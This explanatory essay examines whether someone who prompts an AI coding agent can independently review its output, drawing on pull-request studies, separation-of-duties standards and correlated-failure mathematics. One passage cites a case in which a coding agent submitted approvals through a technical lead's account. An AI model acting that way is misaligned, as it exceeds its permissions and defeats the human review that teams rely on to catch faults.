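# Can the person who prompted an AI also review its output? Independence in the checking of AI-generated work

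## Who does what when AI-generated work is checked

When an AI system writes code, a report or a legal brief, someone has to decide whether the result is fit to use. For human work, organisations have long brought in a second person to make that decision. For example, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it, or one programmer writes a change and another reads it. Often the only person who checks AI-generated work is the one who asked for it. The value of that check depends on whether it is independent, which means, roughly, that the checker is no more likely to overlook this author's mistakes than comparable mistakes from another source.

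Most of the direct evidence comes from software, because software teams leave records of who did what. The usual record is the pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code with a description and a discussion attached. Other people can read and comment on the changes, which is called code review. The changes enter the shared code when someone merges the pull request.

A coding agent is an AI system that can edit files and run programs without a person directing each step. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-hosting site, sells one called Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can research a project, draw up a plan, change the code and run automated tests in its own environment. GitHub's introductory guide describes the usual sequence, in which a person assigns a task and the agent plans the work, opens a pull request, writes the code, runs the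 tests and then requests that person's review.

### A refund rule, from request to acceptance

Later sections return to the following fictional example. A developer at an online shop asks a coding agent for a rule that allows refunds "within 30 days". The developer means 30 days from purchase but doesn't say so. Under the shop's published terms, the 30 days run from delivery. The agent also reads the project's file of standing instructions with every request, and one instruction is to count days in the customer's local time.

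The agent writes the rule, which counts from the date of purchase, as the developer would have wanted, but uses the server's time zone, UTC. The agent then writes a few tests that run the rule on sample orders and compare the results with the expected ones, and they all pass. It opens a pull request and briefly summarizes the change as a new 30-day refund window with passing tests. A colleague reads the summary and approves the request, and the rule goes live.

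Suppose a customer in California buys a kettle on 1 March and receives it on 8 March. Under the terms she has until 7 April to return it. The code closes the window on 31 March, so the shop turns down a request on 3 April that it had promised to honour. This is a specification fault: the output meets the specification, but the specification is wrong or incomplete. (The specification is the whole statement of what the output should do, including the prompt and any acceptance criteria.)

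The time zone is a separate problem. Five in the afternoon on 31 March in California is midnight in UTC, so the window closes seven hours early even by the developer's own understanding of when it should close. This is a generation fault because the output departs from the specification.

The distinction matters because finding the two faults requires different knowledge. Someone who has the code and the standing instructions can find the time-zone error. But they couldn't learn from the code, the instructions or the tests that the clock should start at delivery, because that fact is in the shop's terms. GitHub's guide to reviewing AI-generated code makes a similar distinction. It puts tests and automated analysis first, then has the reviewer ask separately, "Does this code solve the right problem?"

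Five roles appear in the story.

| Role | What the holder does | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompter | States the task to the AI system and steers it to a result | The developer |
| Generator | Produces the output | The coding agent |
| Reviewer | Examines the output for faults | The colleague, who read only the summary |
| Approver | Has the authority to accept the output | The colleague |
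| Accountable person | Answers for the result once it is in use | The developer, the team or the company, depending on the shop's rules |

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, distinguish endorsement, which is clear acceptance of a particular change, from accountability for the code afterwards. A team can be accountable for code that nobody clearly endorsed, for instance when the project's settings merge a change automatically once its tests pass.

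### One person, several roles

The tools don't require each of the five roles to be held by someone different. In Microsoft's training material for the Copilot agent, a single "you" assigns the task, reviews the draft, requests changes and approves. The agent can also start on a schedule or when someone files a bug report. The closest thing to a prompter is then whoever set up the automation, perhaps months earlier.

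The generator also does more than it used to. GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) that the agent revises the description of its own pull request as it responds to feedback. In the refund example, the summary the colleague reads can therefore come from the same system that wrote the code. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended its AI reviewer to pull requests opened by bots, including its own agent. Five days later, it let administrators allow that reviewer to approve pull requests as well (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

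Several research teams have published findings that bear on how often one person does most of this work. They all used AIDev, a dataset of about 933,000 pull requests by five coding agents. Full records exist for about 33,600 of them, from projects with some following on GitHub. Chung and Hassan found that over 90% of the pull requests they analysed dated from April to September 2025, so the data cover an early stage of the practice. Because the teams share a dataset, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had collected its own data.

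*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the account that submitted a merged pull request also merged it in 77.51% of cases for agent pull requests, against 57.63% for human ones. Chung and Hassan attribute only 0.24% of merges in the dataset to automated accounts, so the submitter who merges is nearly always a human account, presumably the prompter's. Merging one's own work was already common before agents, as the human figure indicates.

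A colleague may have looked at a change before its author merged it. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found that when a person submitted work done with an agent, 79.0% of the merged pull requests had no review or comment from any other person, compared with 19.8% for work done without an agent in the same projects over the same period. They suspect that people give agents the easier jobs, which would explain part of the gap, but they did not test this.

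The paper also reports that when the agent submitted the pull request under its own account, only 1.3% closed without some human response. This seems to point the other way, but it doesn't show that anyone besides the prompter responded. The count excludes feedback from the account that created the pull request, and here that account is a bot, so the prompter's own comments would count as another person's feedback.

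*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.38% of agent pull requests had no recorded review. Of those that had one, 58.77% were reviewed only by AI systems, so about 16% of all agent pull requests had a human reviewer. Much of this low review rate seems to reflect which projects use agents. Within projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, agent work went unreviewed slightly less often than human work (28.92% against 34.52%), and nearly the same share had at least one human reviewer (about 30% against 31%).

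In those projects, humans wrote different kinds of comments on agent and human pull requests. About 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a command to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. A person who gives such an instruction is steering the output, which is prompting by the definitions above, even though the comment is recorded under "review".

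*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent pull requests without review fell steadily over the period it covers, while the share for human pull requests held roughly level. It also finds that projects that merge without review seem to do so selectively: they merged 69% of agent changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agent bug fixes.

All of these counts come from platform logs, which lack detail. Chung and Hassan point out that the logs record a thirty-second "looks good to me" and a careful reading in the same way, and that when automation carries out a merge, the log shows what executed it rather than who decided on it. An approval can also carry the name of a person who didn't submit it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where a coding agent submitted approvals through the technical lead's account.

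### Why organisations separated author from checker

The principle that nobody should complete a sensitive task alone is known in accounting as segregation or separation of duties. Banks often call it the four-eyes rule, which requires two people to agree before an action takes effect. GitHub's 2023 post *Generative AI-enabled compliance for software development* traces the idea from accounting into technology and presents code review as its main form in software, since review keeps a single person or account from moving code forward alone.

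Official texts on separation of duties mostly address wrongdoing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes separation of duties in its catalogue of security controls as AC-5. The text, which Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces, says the purpose is to limit abuse of privileges and "malevolent activity without collusion". The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* reasons that two people are much less likely to conspire than one person is to misbehave alone, so it lists development and testing among the jobs that different people should do. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for software supply chains, applies the principle to contractors, whom a company can bar from moving code they wrote into live use.

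The second person is also meant to catch honest mistakes. Tarleton State University's control catalogue covers mistakes and misconduct in one phrase, "errors and/or abuse", but a single measure doesn't deal with both equally well. To prevent misconduct, the second person mainly has to be someone who would refuse to take part, and having to involve such a person is already a deterrent. To catch mistakes, an honest second person also has to examine the work and know something that the author missed or got wrong.

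The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has a rule that serves both aims. As WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces it, companies that review code by hand before release must have each change reviewed by "individuals other than the originating code author" who also know secure coding and review techniques. Management must then approve the release. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, a vendor's paraphrase, adds that "management" can be a person with formal responsibility for releases who is neither author nor reviewer. Requiring a different person makes fraud harder. The rule also requires expertise because the reviewer has to find faults.

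Nobody misbehaves in the refund example. The colleague is a different person, with a separate account and no stake in the change, and would very likely have stopped a rule that sent refunds to the developer's own bank account if the summary had mentioned it. But the colleague's approval gave no protection against error, because the summary the colleague read mentioned neither fault.

### When the author is not a person

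These rules assume the work has a human author. Stanford UIT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews*, an internal policy of the university's IT department, repeats the card standard's phrase about reviewers "other than the originating code author". The phrase is clear when a person typed the code, but it can be read two ways when applied to the refund rule. If the agent is the author, the developer may review the code alone, but if the developer is the author, the shop needs the colleague. The wording doesn't settle which reading is correct, and the review rule's value depends on it.

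Some projects set these roles by written policy. LLVM, an open-source project that supplies components for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool they like, but under the LLVM AI Tool Use Policy the contributor "is always the author" and is fully accountable. Contributors must read and review everything an AI system wrote for them before they ask anyone else to. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the message that introduced the policy, explains that nuisance contributions had grown over 2025 and that the project wanted a human to attest that each contribution was worth a maintainer's time. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* also requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, and it bars AI agents from adding the sign-off that certifies a contribution's legal origin. Similarly, under GitHub's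 *Review output from Copilot*, the prompter's approval does not count towards a required number of approvals.

Such policies settle who answers for the code, which may be the most urgent question for a maintainer with too many submissions. They don't make the prompter an author in the traditional sense. A programmer who writes a refund rule by hand has to choose a time zone, or use a function that chooses one, and carries any misunderstanding behind that choice into the review. The developer in the example never thought about time zones, and so reviews that part of the code as an outsider, much as the colleague does. But the developer believed that the 30 days start at purchase before the agent wrote any code, and still believes it when checking the result. The old rules have no category for someone who writes the request and then reads the code as a reviewer.

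*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes replacing human approval of most changes with automated sign-off by agents, which it considers sufficient for small features, bug fixes and other routine work. Developers would become "specifiers" and "orchestrators" who state requirements precisely and step in when the agent is uncertain or the stakes are high. The refund rule is a small feature, so it would probably need only the agents' sign-off. A capable AI reviewer might well catch the time-zone error. The starting-date error is harder to catch, because the proposal relies on the developer to state the requirement precisely, and this developer believed that "within 30 days" was already precise.

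## What independence means

The refund rule went live with two faults even though the colleague who approved it was not the developer. People call a check "independent" because of several properties, and a reviewer can have one without the others. The table lists five, each with a case in which the other four are missing. In the first four cases, the shop has not made anyone answerable for the rule.

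| Property | What it is | A case with only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Author and reviewer are different persons or accounts | One trainee writes the refund rule and another approves it. Both took the same course, heard the same mistaken briefing and know little about dates. |
| Independence | The reviewer is no more likely to miss this author's faults than comparable faults from elsewhere | A trainee tosses a coin to decide whether to accept their own rule. Half of all faults would get through, whoever made them. |
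| Competence | The reviewer finds most of the faults in the work they examine | The shop's best programmer rereads their own rule. They spot most slips in anyone's code, but still believe that the 30 days start at purchase. |
| Diversity | Author and reviewer differ in knowledge, method or tools | A trainee checks their own rule with a spreadsheet, a tool they barely know, and again counts from purchase. |
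| Accountability | Someone answers for the result | The owner of a one-person shop answers for a rule that they wrote, and can't tell whether it is right. |

A shop wants a check with a low escape rate, the share of all outputs that are faulty and pass. The coin toss example shows that independence can't achieve this without competence. Diversity can make a check more independent, but only if the difference bears on the fault. In the spreadsheet example, the trainee uses a new tool but keeps the old assumption. Accountability gives someone a reason to arrange a good check, but it doesn't find faults. Ghanem (2026) also separates independence from accountability in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that build, defend and test software. He accepts that a machine can sometimes supply independent judgement, but argues that people must remain accountable.

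### Independence on the organisation chart

Engineering standards usually describe independence in terms of who works for whom. One example is IEEE Std 1012, which covers verification and validation, the work of checking that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. The engineers' association IEEE published the current edition in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). According to Ghanem, the standard defines three kinds of independence and reserves the term "independent verification and validation" for work by an organisation that has all three.

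- Technical independence means, broadly, that the people who check the system did not develop it and form their own view of it.
- Managerial independence means that they decide what to examine and how, without direction from the developer's managers.
- Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control their budget.

IEEE (2012) puts the definition in an annex marked "informative", so it explains the term but does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. Others have made independence a requirement. For example, a Malaysian government guide, *Section 2.2 Definition of V&V and IV&V*, requires outside verifiers to be independent of the development team in all three respects, from the requirements stage through maintenance.

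Each kind of independence removes a reason a fault might go uncorrected. A reviewer whose budget depends on the developer may drop an awkward finding, and one who reports to the developer's manager may be told not to check a certain module. Technical independence most directly affects what the reviewer is able to see, since a person who helped design the system probably brings its assumptions to the review.

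However, these are facts about organisations. Ghanem argues that they stand in for a statistical property and can hold without it. His example is two organisations that fully satisfy the standard but license the same AI model, and so share its blind spots. This can also happen without AI. An outside reviewer with a separate manager and budget will pass the refund rule if they learned the shop's terms from the same mistaken briefing as the developer.

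The organisational tests have the practical advantage that anyone can apply them before work starts. Establishing the statistical property requires a record of which faults the reviewer found and which they missed.

### From two error rates to an escape rate

Consider all the tasks that an author handles over some period. For each task x, let b(x) be the chance that the author makes a fault and t(x) the chance that the reviewer would miss a fault in that task. Suppose for now that, on any given task, the reviewer's chance of missing a fault is the same whoever made it. The chance that a faulty result gets through on task x is then b(x) multiplied by t(x), and the escape rate is the average of that product over all tasks:

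escape rate = E[b(x) t(x)]

Here E stands for the average, with common tasks counting for more than rare ones. It is tempting to take a shortcut and multiply the two averages, the author's overall fault rate and the reviewer's overall miss rate. The result generally differs from the true escape rate by an amount that statisticians call the covariance:

E[b(x) t(x)] = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the reviewer's miss rate tends to be higher on tasks where the author is more likely to make faults, and negative when it tends to be lower on those tasks. If the miss rate is the same on every task, the covariance is zero and the shortcut gives the right answer. Author and reviewer are statistically independent when the covariance is zero.

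Suppose that 90% of an author's tasks are easy and 10% are hard, with the following error rates.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, out of 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the author makes a fault, b | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Chance that the reviewer misses a fault, t | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.088 |
| Faulty results | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Faulty results that pass review | 1.8 | 56 | 57.8 |

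Someone who knew only the overall rates would multiply 0.17 by 0.088 and expect an escape rate of about 1.5%, or 15 faulty results in every 1,000 tasks. The true rate is 5.8%, or 58 in 1,000, and nearly all of those come from the hard tasks. The covariance accounts for the whole difference of 4.3 percentage points.

The reason is that a fault is evidence that the task was hard. Only 10% of tasks are hard, but 80 of the author's 170 faults (47%) occur on them. Nearly half of the author's faults are therefore on tasks where the reviewer is weak, and the reviewer misses 34% of all the faults (57.8 out of 170). If the author's faults fell evenly across all tasks, the same reviewer would miss only 8.8%.

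Ghanem measures the dependence with the coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed escape rate divided by the rate expected if author and reviewer failed independently. Here it is 5.8% over 1.5%, or about 3.9. Dividing the reviewer's miss rate on this author's faults (34%) by the reviewer's miss rate on faults from elsewhere (8.8%) gives the same number. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A higher ratio means that author and reviewer fail together more often than they would by chance, and a lower ratio means less often.

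A good ratio does not prove that the check is good. If the reviewer in this example decided by tossing a coin, the ratio would be exactly 1, but 85 faulty results in 1,000 would pass, compared with 58 for the reviewer who struggles on hard tasks. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the miss rate.

The ratio also depends on where the comparison faults come from. Suppose a second author finds the same tasks hard and makes faults in the same proportions. The reviewer would miss 34% of that author's faults too, so comparing the two authors would give a ratio of 1, even though the reviewer is the same. If the comparison faults are evenly spread, the ratio reflects every reason why the author and reviewer fail together, including the difficulty of the tasks. Matching the faults for difficulty removes that effect, so the ratio reflects only what the reviewer shares with this author, such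 as a misreading of the refund terms. Anyone who reports a ratio should therefore say which comparison faults they used.

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer misses faults on a given task at the same rate whoever made them, which is often too optimistic. If the developer tells the colleague "it's 30 days from purchase" and then asks for a review, the colleague becomes more likely to miss that very fault, whether or not refund rules are hard. Ghanem makes the same point about a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view. *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the mathematics to teams that influence one another, for instance through shared corrections or test cases. In the worked example, the reviewer would at worst miss all of the author's faults, making the escape rate 17% and the ratio about 11.

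### Why people who work apart go wrong in the same places

The mathematics comes from attempts to make critical software safe by writing it several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer most of them give. If the programs fail independently, adding a few versions should make a wrong majority extremely rare.

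Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was unrealistic even for teams that never speak to each other. For each input x that the software might receive, they considered the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it, θ(x). If one picks two programmers at random, the chance that both their programs fail on that particular input is θ(x) squared, since neither programmer affects the other. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

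E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. In every other case, the two programs fail together more often than they would if they were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with a chance of 0.4, and under another with a chance of 0.6. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but the chance of two tails is 0.26 rather than 0.25, because if one coin lands tails, the condition is more likely to be the one that favours tails. This happens even though the coins don't influence each other, and the same is true of programmers who face the same hard input.

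Programs that rarely fail can still tend to fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a hypothetical example with five possible inputs and four possible programs, where all the failures are concentrated on inputs that seldom arise. A program picked at random fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs picked at random both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

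A voting system may need many more versions of a program when their failures aren't independent. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which a single program fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs and the designers want a voting system that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but it would take seventeen with the spread of difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee considered reasonable. They had to assume that spread because nobody had yet measured it. They also found that adding versions makes the system worse on any input where more than half of all programmers would go wrong, because the majority is then more likely to be mistaken.

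An author and a reviewer do different jobs, so their weak spots needn't coincide exactly, and a covariance between their two sets of error rates replaces the variance. Ghanem notes that this covariance can't be negative if both sets of error rates rise with the same underlying difficulty. Similarly, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) show in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that when two people apply the same method to the same program, the second finds fewer of the remaining faults than independence would suggest, because the faults that survived the first check tend to be those the method is bad at finding.

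### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other.

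Every program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers used a different set for each student's program, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave correct results on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Based on their individual failure rates, independent programs would have had about 126 such joint failures, roughly a tenth as many. Knight and Leveson put the gap at 100 standard deviations, which rules out chance. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

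The shared faults show how people working separately can make the same mistake. Four students compared the cosines of two angles, although the specification told them to compare the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds its numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them may be zero but forgot that it may also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in every case where the second did.

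The programmers' different backgrounds did little to prevent shared faults. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined appeared at both universities, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. The researchers believed that none of the shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier project had tested and corrected, which would make them generation faults. The experiment could easily have missed a mistake in the specification, because the reference program followed the same specification and would have given the same wrong answer.

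The experiment covered one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accused them of misdescribing it. The central finding has held up reasonably well since. Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review reports similar results from later experiments, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found that failures also clustered when AI agents wrote the programs.

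The experiment's main limitation for review is that it compared authors with other authors. A reviewer reads an existing solution and may notice a missing case that they would have forgotten themselves, but they may also be persuaded by the author's reasoning. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger. It does show that a good deal of dependence remained even though the parties had no contact and the two campuses were several thousand kilometres apart.

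### How a different method can do better

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, modeled what happens when the two teams also work in different ways. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns can be negative. They found that, in theory, this can produce "better than independent failure behavior".

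The easy and hard tasks from earlier illustrate this. Suppose a specialist reviewer misses 9.5% of faults on easy tasks, where they get bored, and only 2.5% on hard ones. Their average miss rate over all tasks is the same 8.8% as before. About 11 faulty results in 1,000 would pass, compared with 58 for the original reviewer and 15 under independence, giving a coincident-failure ratio of about 0.7.

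Some experimental evidence shows that this can happen with checks. Littlewood and colleagues reanalysed a study in which students learned the principles of railway signalling and then looked for faults in two simulated signalling programs. The researchers had deliberately inserted eight faults in each program. Twenty-seven of the students read the code and 36 ran tests on it. The two groups often had very different weaknesses. In the second program, 94% of the testers missed one fault, but only 15% of the code readers did. Another fault was missed by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers.

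From these individual miss rates, the authors calculated what share of the faults would survive two checks.

| Checks applied | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One reader and one tester, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A mixed pair did best on both programs. It did slightly worse than independence would give on the first program and better on the second, where the ratio was about 0.8. With only eight faults in each program, the difference between these results may be partly luck. The figures also assume that the two checkers don't influence each other, but in an office they might.

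It is much harder to know in advance that two methods will complement each other. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify a claim of negative covariance between two versions of a real program. Feldt (1998) points out that Littlewood and Miller's theorem in favour of diverse methods holds on average over all the programs a method might produce, so it may fail for a particular pair of programs. If the second method is much worse than the first, applying the first twice can also leave fewer faults than using both, however different the methods are.

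### Is anyone ever independent?

Given these results, a reader might object that it seems pointless to require a reviewer to be independent, since no two people ever are. Some tasks are always harder than others, and people who work in the same field share training, textbooks and habits.

The objection's premise is close to the truth, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because independence is a matter of degree. The ratio can take any value from below 1 upwards, and checks with quite a high ratio can still be worth doing. In the worked example, the author and reviewer are far from independent, yet the review cuts the share of faulty results from 17% to 5.8%.

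The 27 student programs support the same conclusion. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues report that Knight and Leveson also calculated how groups of three programs would have performed by majority vote. On average, the groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs, despite the shared faults. However, some groups did worse than some single programs.

When authors and reviewers aren't independent, a company can't multiply its authors' fault rate by its reviewers' general miss rate to work out how much faulty work gets through. In the worked example, doing so would underestimate the problem almost fourfold. Littlewood and colleagues draw the same lesson for software: two programs that each fail once in a thousand times don't make a system that fails once in a million, and you have to measure the pair together to find out how good it is.

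Because independence comes in degrees, a shop can weigh it against other qualities when choosing a reviewer. If the reviewer in the worked example kept the same average miss rate but brought the ratio down from 3.9 to 2, escapes would fall from 58 to 30 per 1,000 tasks. A new reviewer with a ratio of exactly 1 would be more independent, but one that missed more than 34% of faults would let through more faulty work than before.

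## Can the prompter be an independent reviewer?

Suppose the colleague is on holiday and the developer reviews the refund rule alone. The developer has a fair chance of noticing that the code uses the server's time zone, but almost no chance of noticing that the 30 days start on the wrong date. Whether the developer counts as an independent reviewer therefore depends largely on which fault we are considering.

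### The argument against

The argument against the prompter begins with their having supplied the specification, or at least the part that describes this task. Every reviewer has to compare the output with something, and the prompter will naturally compare it with what they asked for. If the request was wrong, an output that matches it will still look correct to them.

A mistaken belief also makes the wrong output look right. The developer believes that the 30 days start at purchase, so they take code that counts from purchase as a sign that the agent understood the task. If the code correctly counted from delivery, they would think it had a bug and probably send it back.

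The prompter also shapes the output. In a typical session, they reject some versions, ask for changes and settle on one. Each correction brings the output closer to what they already think, and they have approved the final version once before they "review" it.

It is hard to tell from public records how much of this steering happens. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found no visible feedback and no changes by a reviewer in 79.1% of them. The figures varied widely between tools, with people visibly intervening in 29 of 49 pull requests by Copilot but only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Perhaps Codex users steer just as much, but in a private session before the pull request exists.

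The last premise is that the prompter wants the task finished. Fixing a fault means more work for the prompter, while a colleague loses little by pointing it out. This counts against the prompter's independence only if prompters read output they requested less carefully than other people's work.

If these premises hold, the prompter isn't independent. Yoshioka and colleagues have a similar worry about their merge counts, that oversight may suffer when the same party submits and merges a change.

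### The argument for

The prompter did not write the output. A programmer who has just written a function by hand remembers what each line was supposed to do, and may see that instead of what the line does. The developer in the example first sees the agent's code when they review it.

Ghanem gives a statistical version of this argument. People and language models learn in different ways and from different material, so he expects a human reviewer and an AI author to share fewer weak spots than two AI systems would. He adds that the way an organisation arranges the review can easily destroy the human reviewer's independence from the AI.

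The prompter also knows the intent best. "Within 30 days" could mean 30 days from purchase, dispatch or delivery. If the agent had chosen dispatch, its code would have matched the wording of the request, and a colleague who had seen only the request would have had no reason to object. The developer would have noticed the mistake immediately. When a specification is merely incomplete, the person who knows what it was meant to say may be the best reviewer.

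Ghanem goes further and argues that only the owner of a requirement can settle whether a specification asks for the right thing. His claim is about who is entitled to decide, and he notes that the owner can still be wrong. In the refund example, though, the developer isn't the owner. The shop made the promise to its customers, and its published terms record it.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The argument against is strongest when the prompter holds a mistaken belief, and the argument for is strongest when the agent slipped or guessed wrongly at something the prompter left out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of the agent's outputs are faulty. In 80 of them the agent departed from the specification, and the prompter misses 20% of these. The other 20 rest on the prompter's own mistaken beliefs, and the prompter misses them all. In total, 36 faulty outputs get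 through.

Now suppose that the developer reviews 100 faulty outputs that colleagues requested, with the same mixture of faults. The developer again misses 20% of the agent's slips, but doesn't share the colleagues' mistaken beliefs and so spots half of them. Only 26 faulty outputs get through. The developer's coincident-failure ratio is therefore about 1.4 overall, 1 for the agent's slips and 2 for mistaken beliefs.

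If the developer gets better at reading code and misses only 5% of the agent's slips, 24 faulty outputs get through instead of 36. The comparison figure falls to 14, so the ratio rises to 1.7. The developer now reviews better but less independently, since their own misconceptions account for 20 of the 24 faulty outputs that get through.

The calculation assumes that the prompter reads the agent's part of the work just as a stranger would. Whether people do this is an empirical question, and psychologists had studied parts of it long before AI could write essays.

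### Do people overlook mistakes in their own text?

Many writers believe they are bad at proofreading their own work. In 1993, psychologists published two experiments on this belief. Participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, they looked for errors such as "The best part of student like is socializing" in one of three texts: their own essay, someone else's essay that they had already read in an error-free version, or one that was new to them.

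The writers found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others. Some familiarity seemed to help, though, since people who had read a clean version of someone else's essay found more errors than people who saw the essay for the first time. The second experiment put two weeks between writing and proofreading, and its results suggested that the writers did worse because they were extremely familiar with their essays, not because there is something special about text one has written oneself.

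If that explanation is right, it favours the prompter, who knows roughly what the output should contain but hasn't composed its sentences. The prompter would then be more like the reader who had seen a preview than like the writer. The resemblance is loose, because that reader had seen a correct version of the same text and the prompter has only an idea of what a correct version would say.

Writers may also be at less of a disadvantage when checking their own text than they suppose. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* describes two further eye-tracking experiments. The first showed no disadvantage for one's own text. In the second, participants studied their own text until it was overfamiliar, and even then the disadvantage was weak and not statistically significant. The kind of error had a bigger influence, as readers missed wrong words more often than misspellings.

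These experiments are about slips in written text. Other research deals with errors of reasoning, which are closer to the refund developer's mistake about dates. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked 237 people in the United States to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again, with what they believed was another person's answer and explanation, and could change their minds.

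For one problem, the researchers presented participants' own answers and explanations as someone else's, and told participants that they had given a different answer. When the researchers later described the swap, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Of the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject their arguments for wrong answers (66%) than for right ones (41%). In a second experiment with 174 people, the overall rejection rate was similar, at 58%.

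Prompters may not judge AI output strictly even though they didn't write it. Participants who fell for the trick also believed that they had given a different answer, so they disagreed with the argument in front of them. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement made them strict. They argue that people examine an argument only superficially when they accept its conclusion, even if the argument is someone else's. The refund developer accepts that the window starts at purchase, so knowing that an agent wrote the code may do little to make them question it.

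The people fooled by the trick were a selected group, because those who had answered correctly were more likely to see through it (64% against 41% of the others). The experiment also didn't vary authorship and disagreement separately, which would be necessary to find out how strictly people judge work that isn't theirs but says what they expected.

### Whose text is it?

The premise that the prompter wants to be finished is partly about attachment. People tend to defend what feels like theirs, so research on "psychological ownership", the feeling that something belongs to you, is somewhat relevant.

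*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text that an AI system wrote for them, but also did not publicly name the AI as its author. Their sense of ownership was stronger when they had more influence on the text.

Longer prompts have a similar effect. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), participants either wrote short stories themselves or wrote prompts of various lengths for an AI to turn into stories. Participants felt more ownership when their prompts were longer, though the effect levelled off once the prompt was 75–100% as long as the story. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) suggests that this is probably because adding detail takes more thought and effort.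 It also cites work in which people felt less ownership when the AI acted as writer than when it acted as editor.

A prompter who typed one sentence may therefore take little pride in the result, which should make it easier to reject. But that detachment could also make them feel that checking it isn't their job. None of these studies counted the errors that participants found, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

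### How well do prompters judge AI-written code?

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known experiment on people who use AI to write code. Its 47 participants, mostly university students, solved short programming problems. Thirty-three of them, chosen at random, had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. The other 14 worked without it, and everyone could search the web. Two researchers graded whether each solution was correct and secure.

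The group with the assistant produced fewer secure solutions in four of the five problems that the researchers analysed.

| Problem | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a piece of text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

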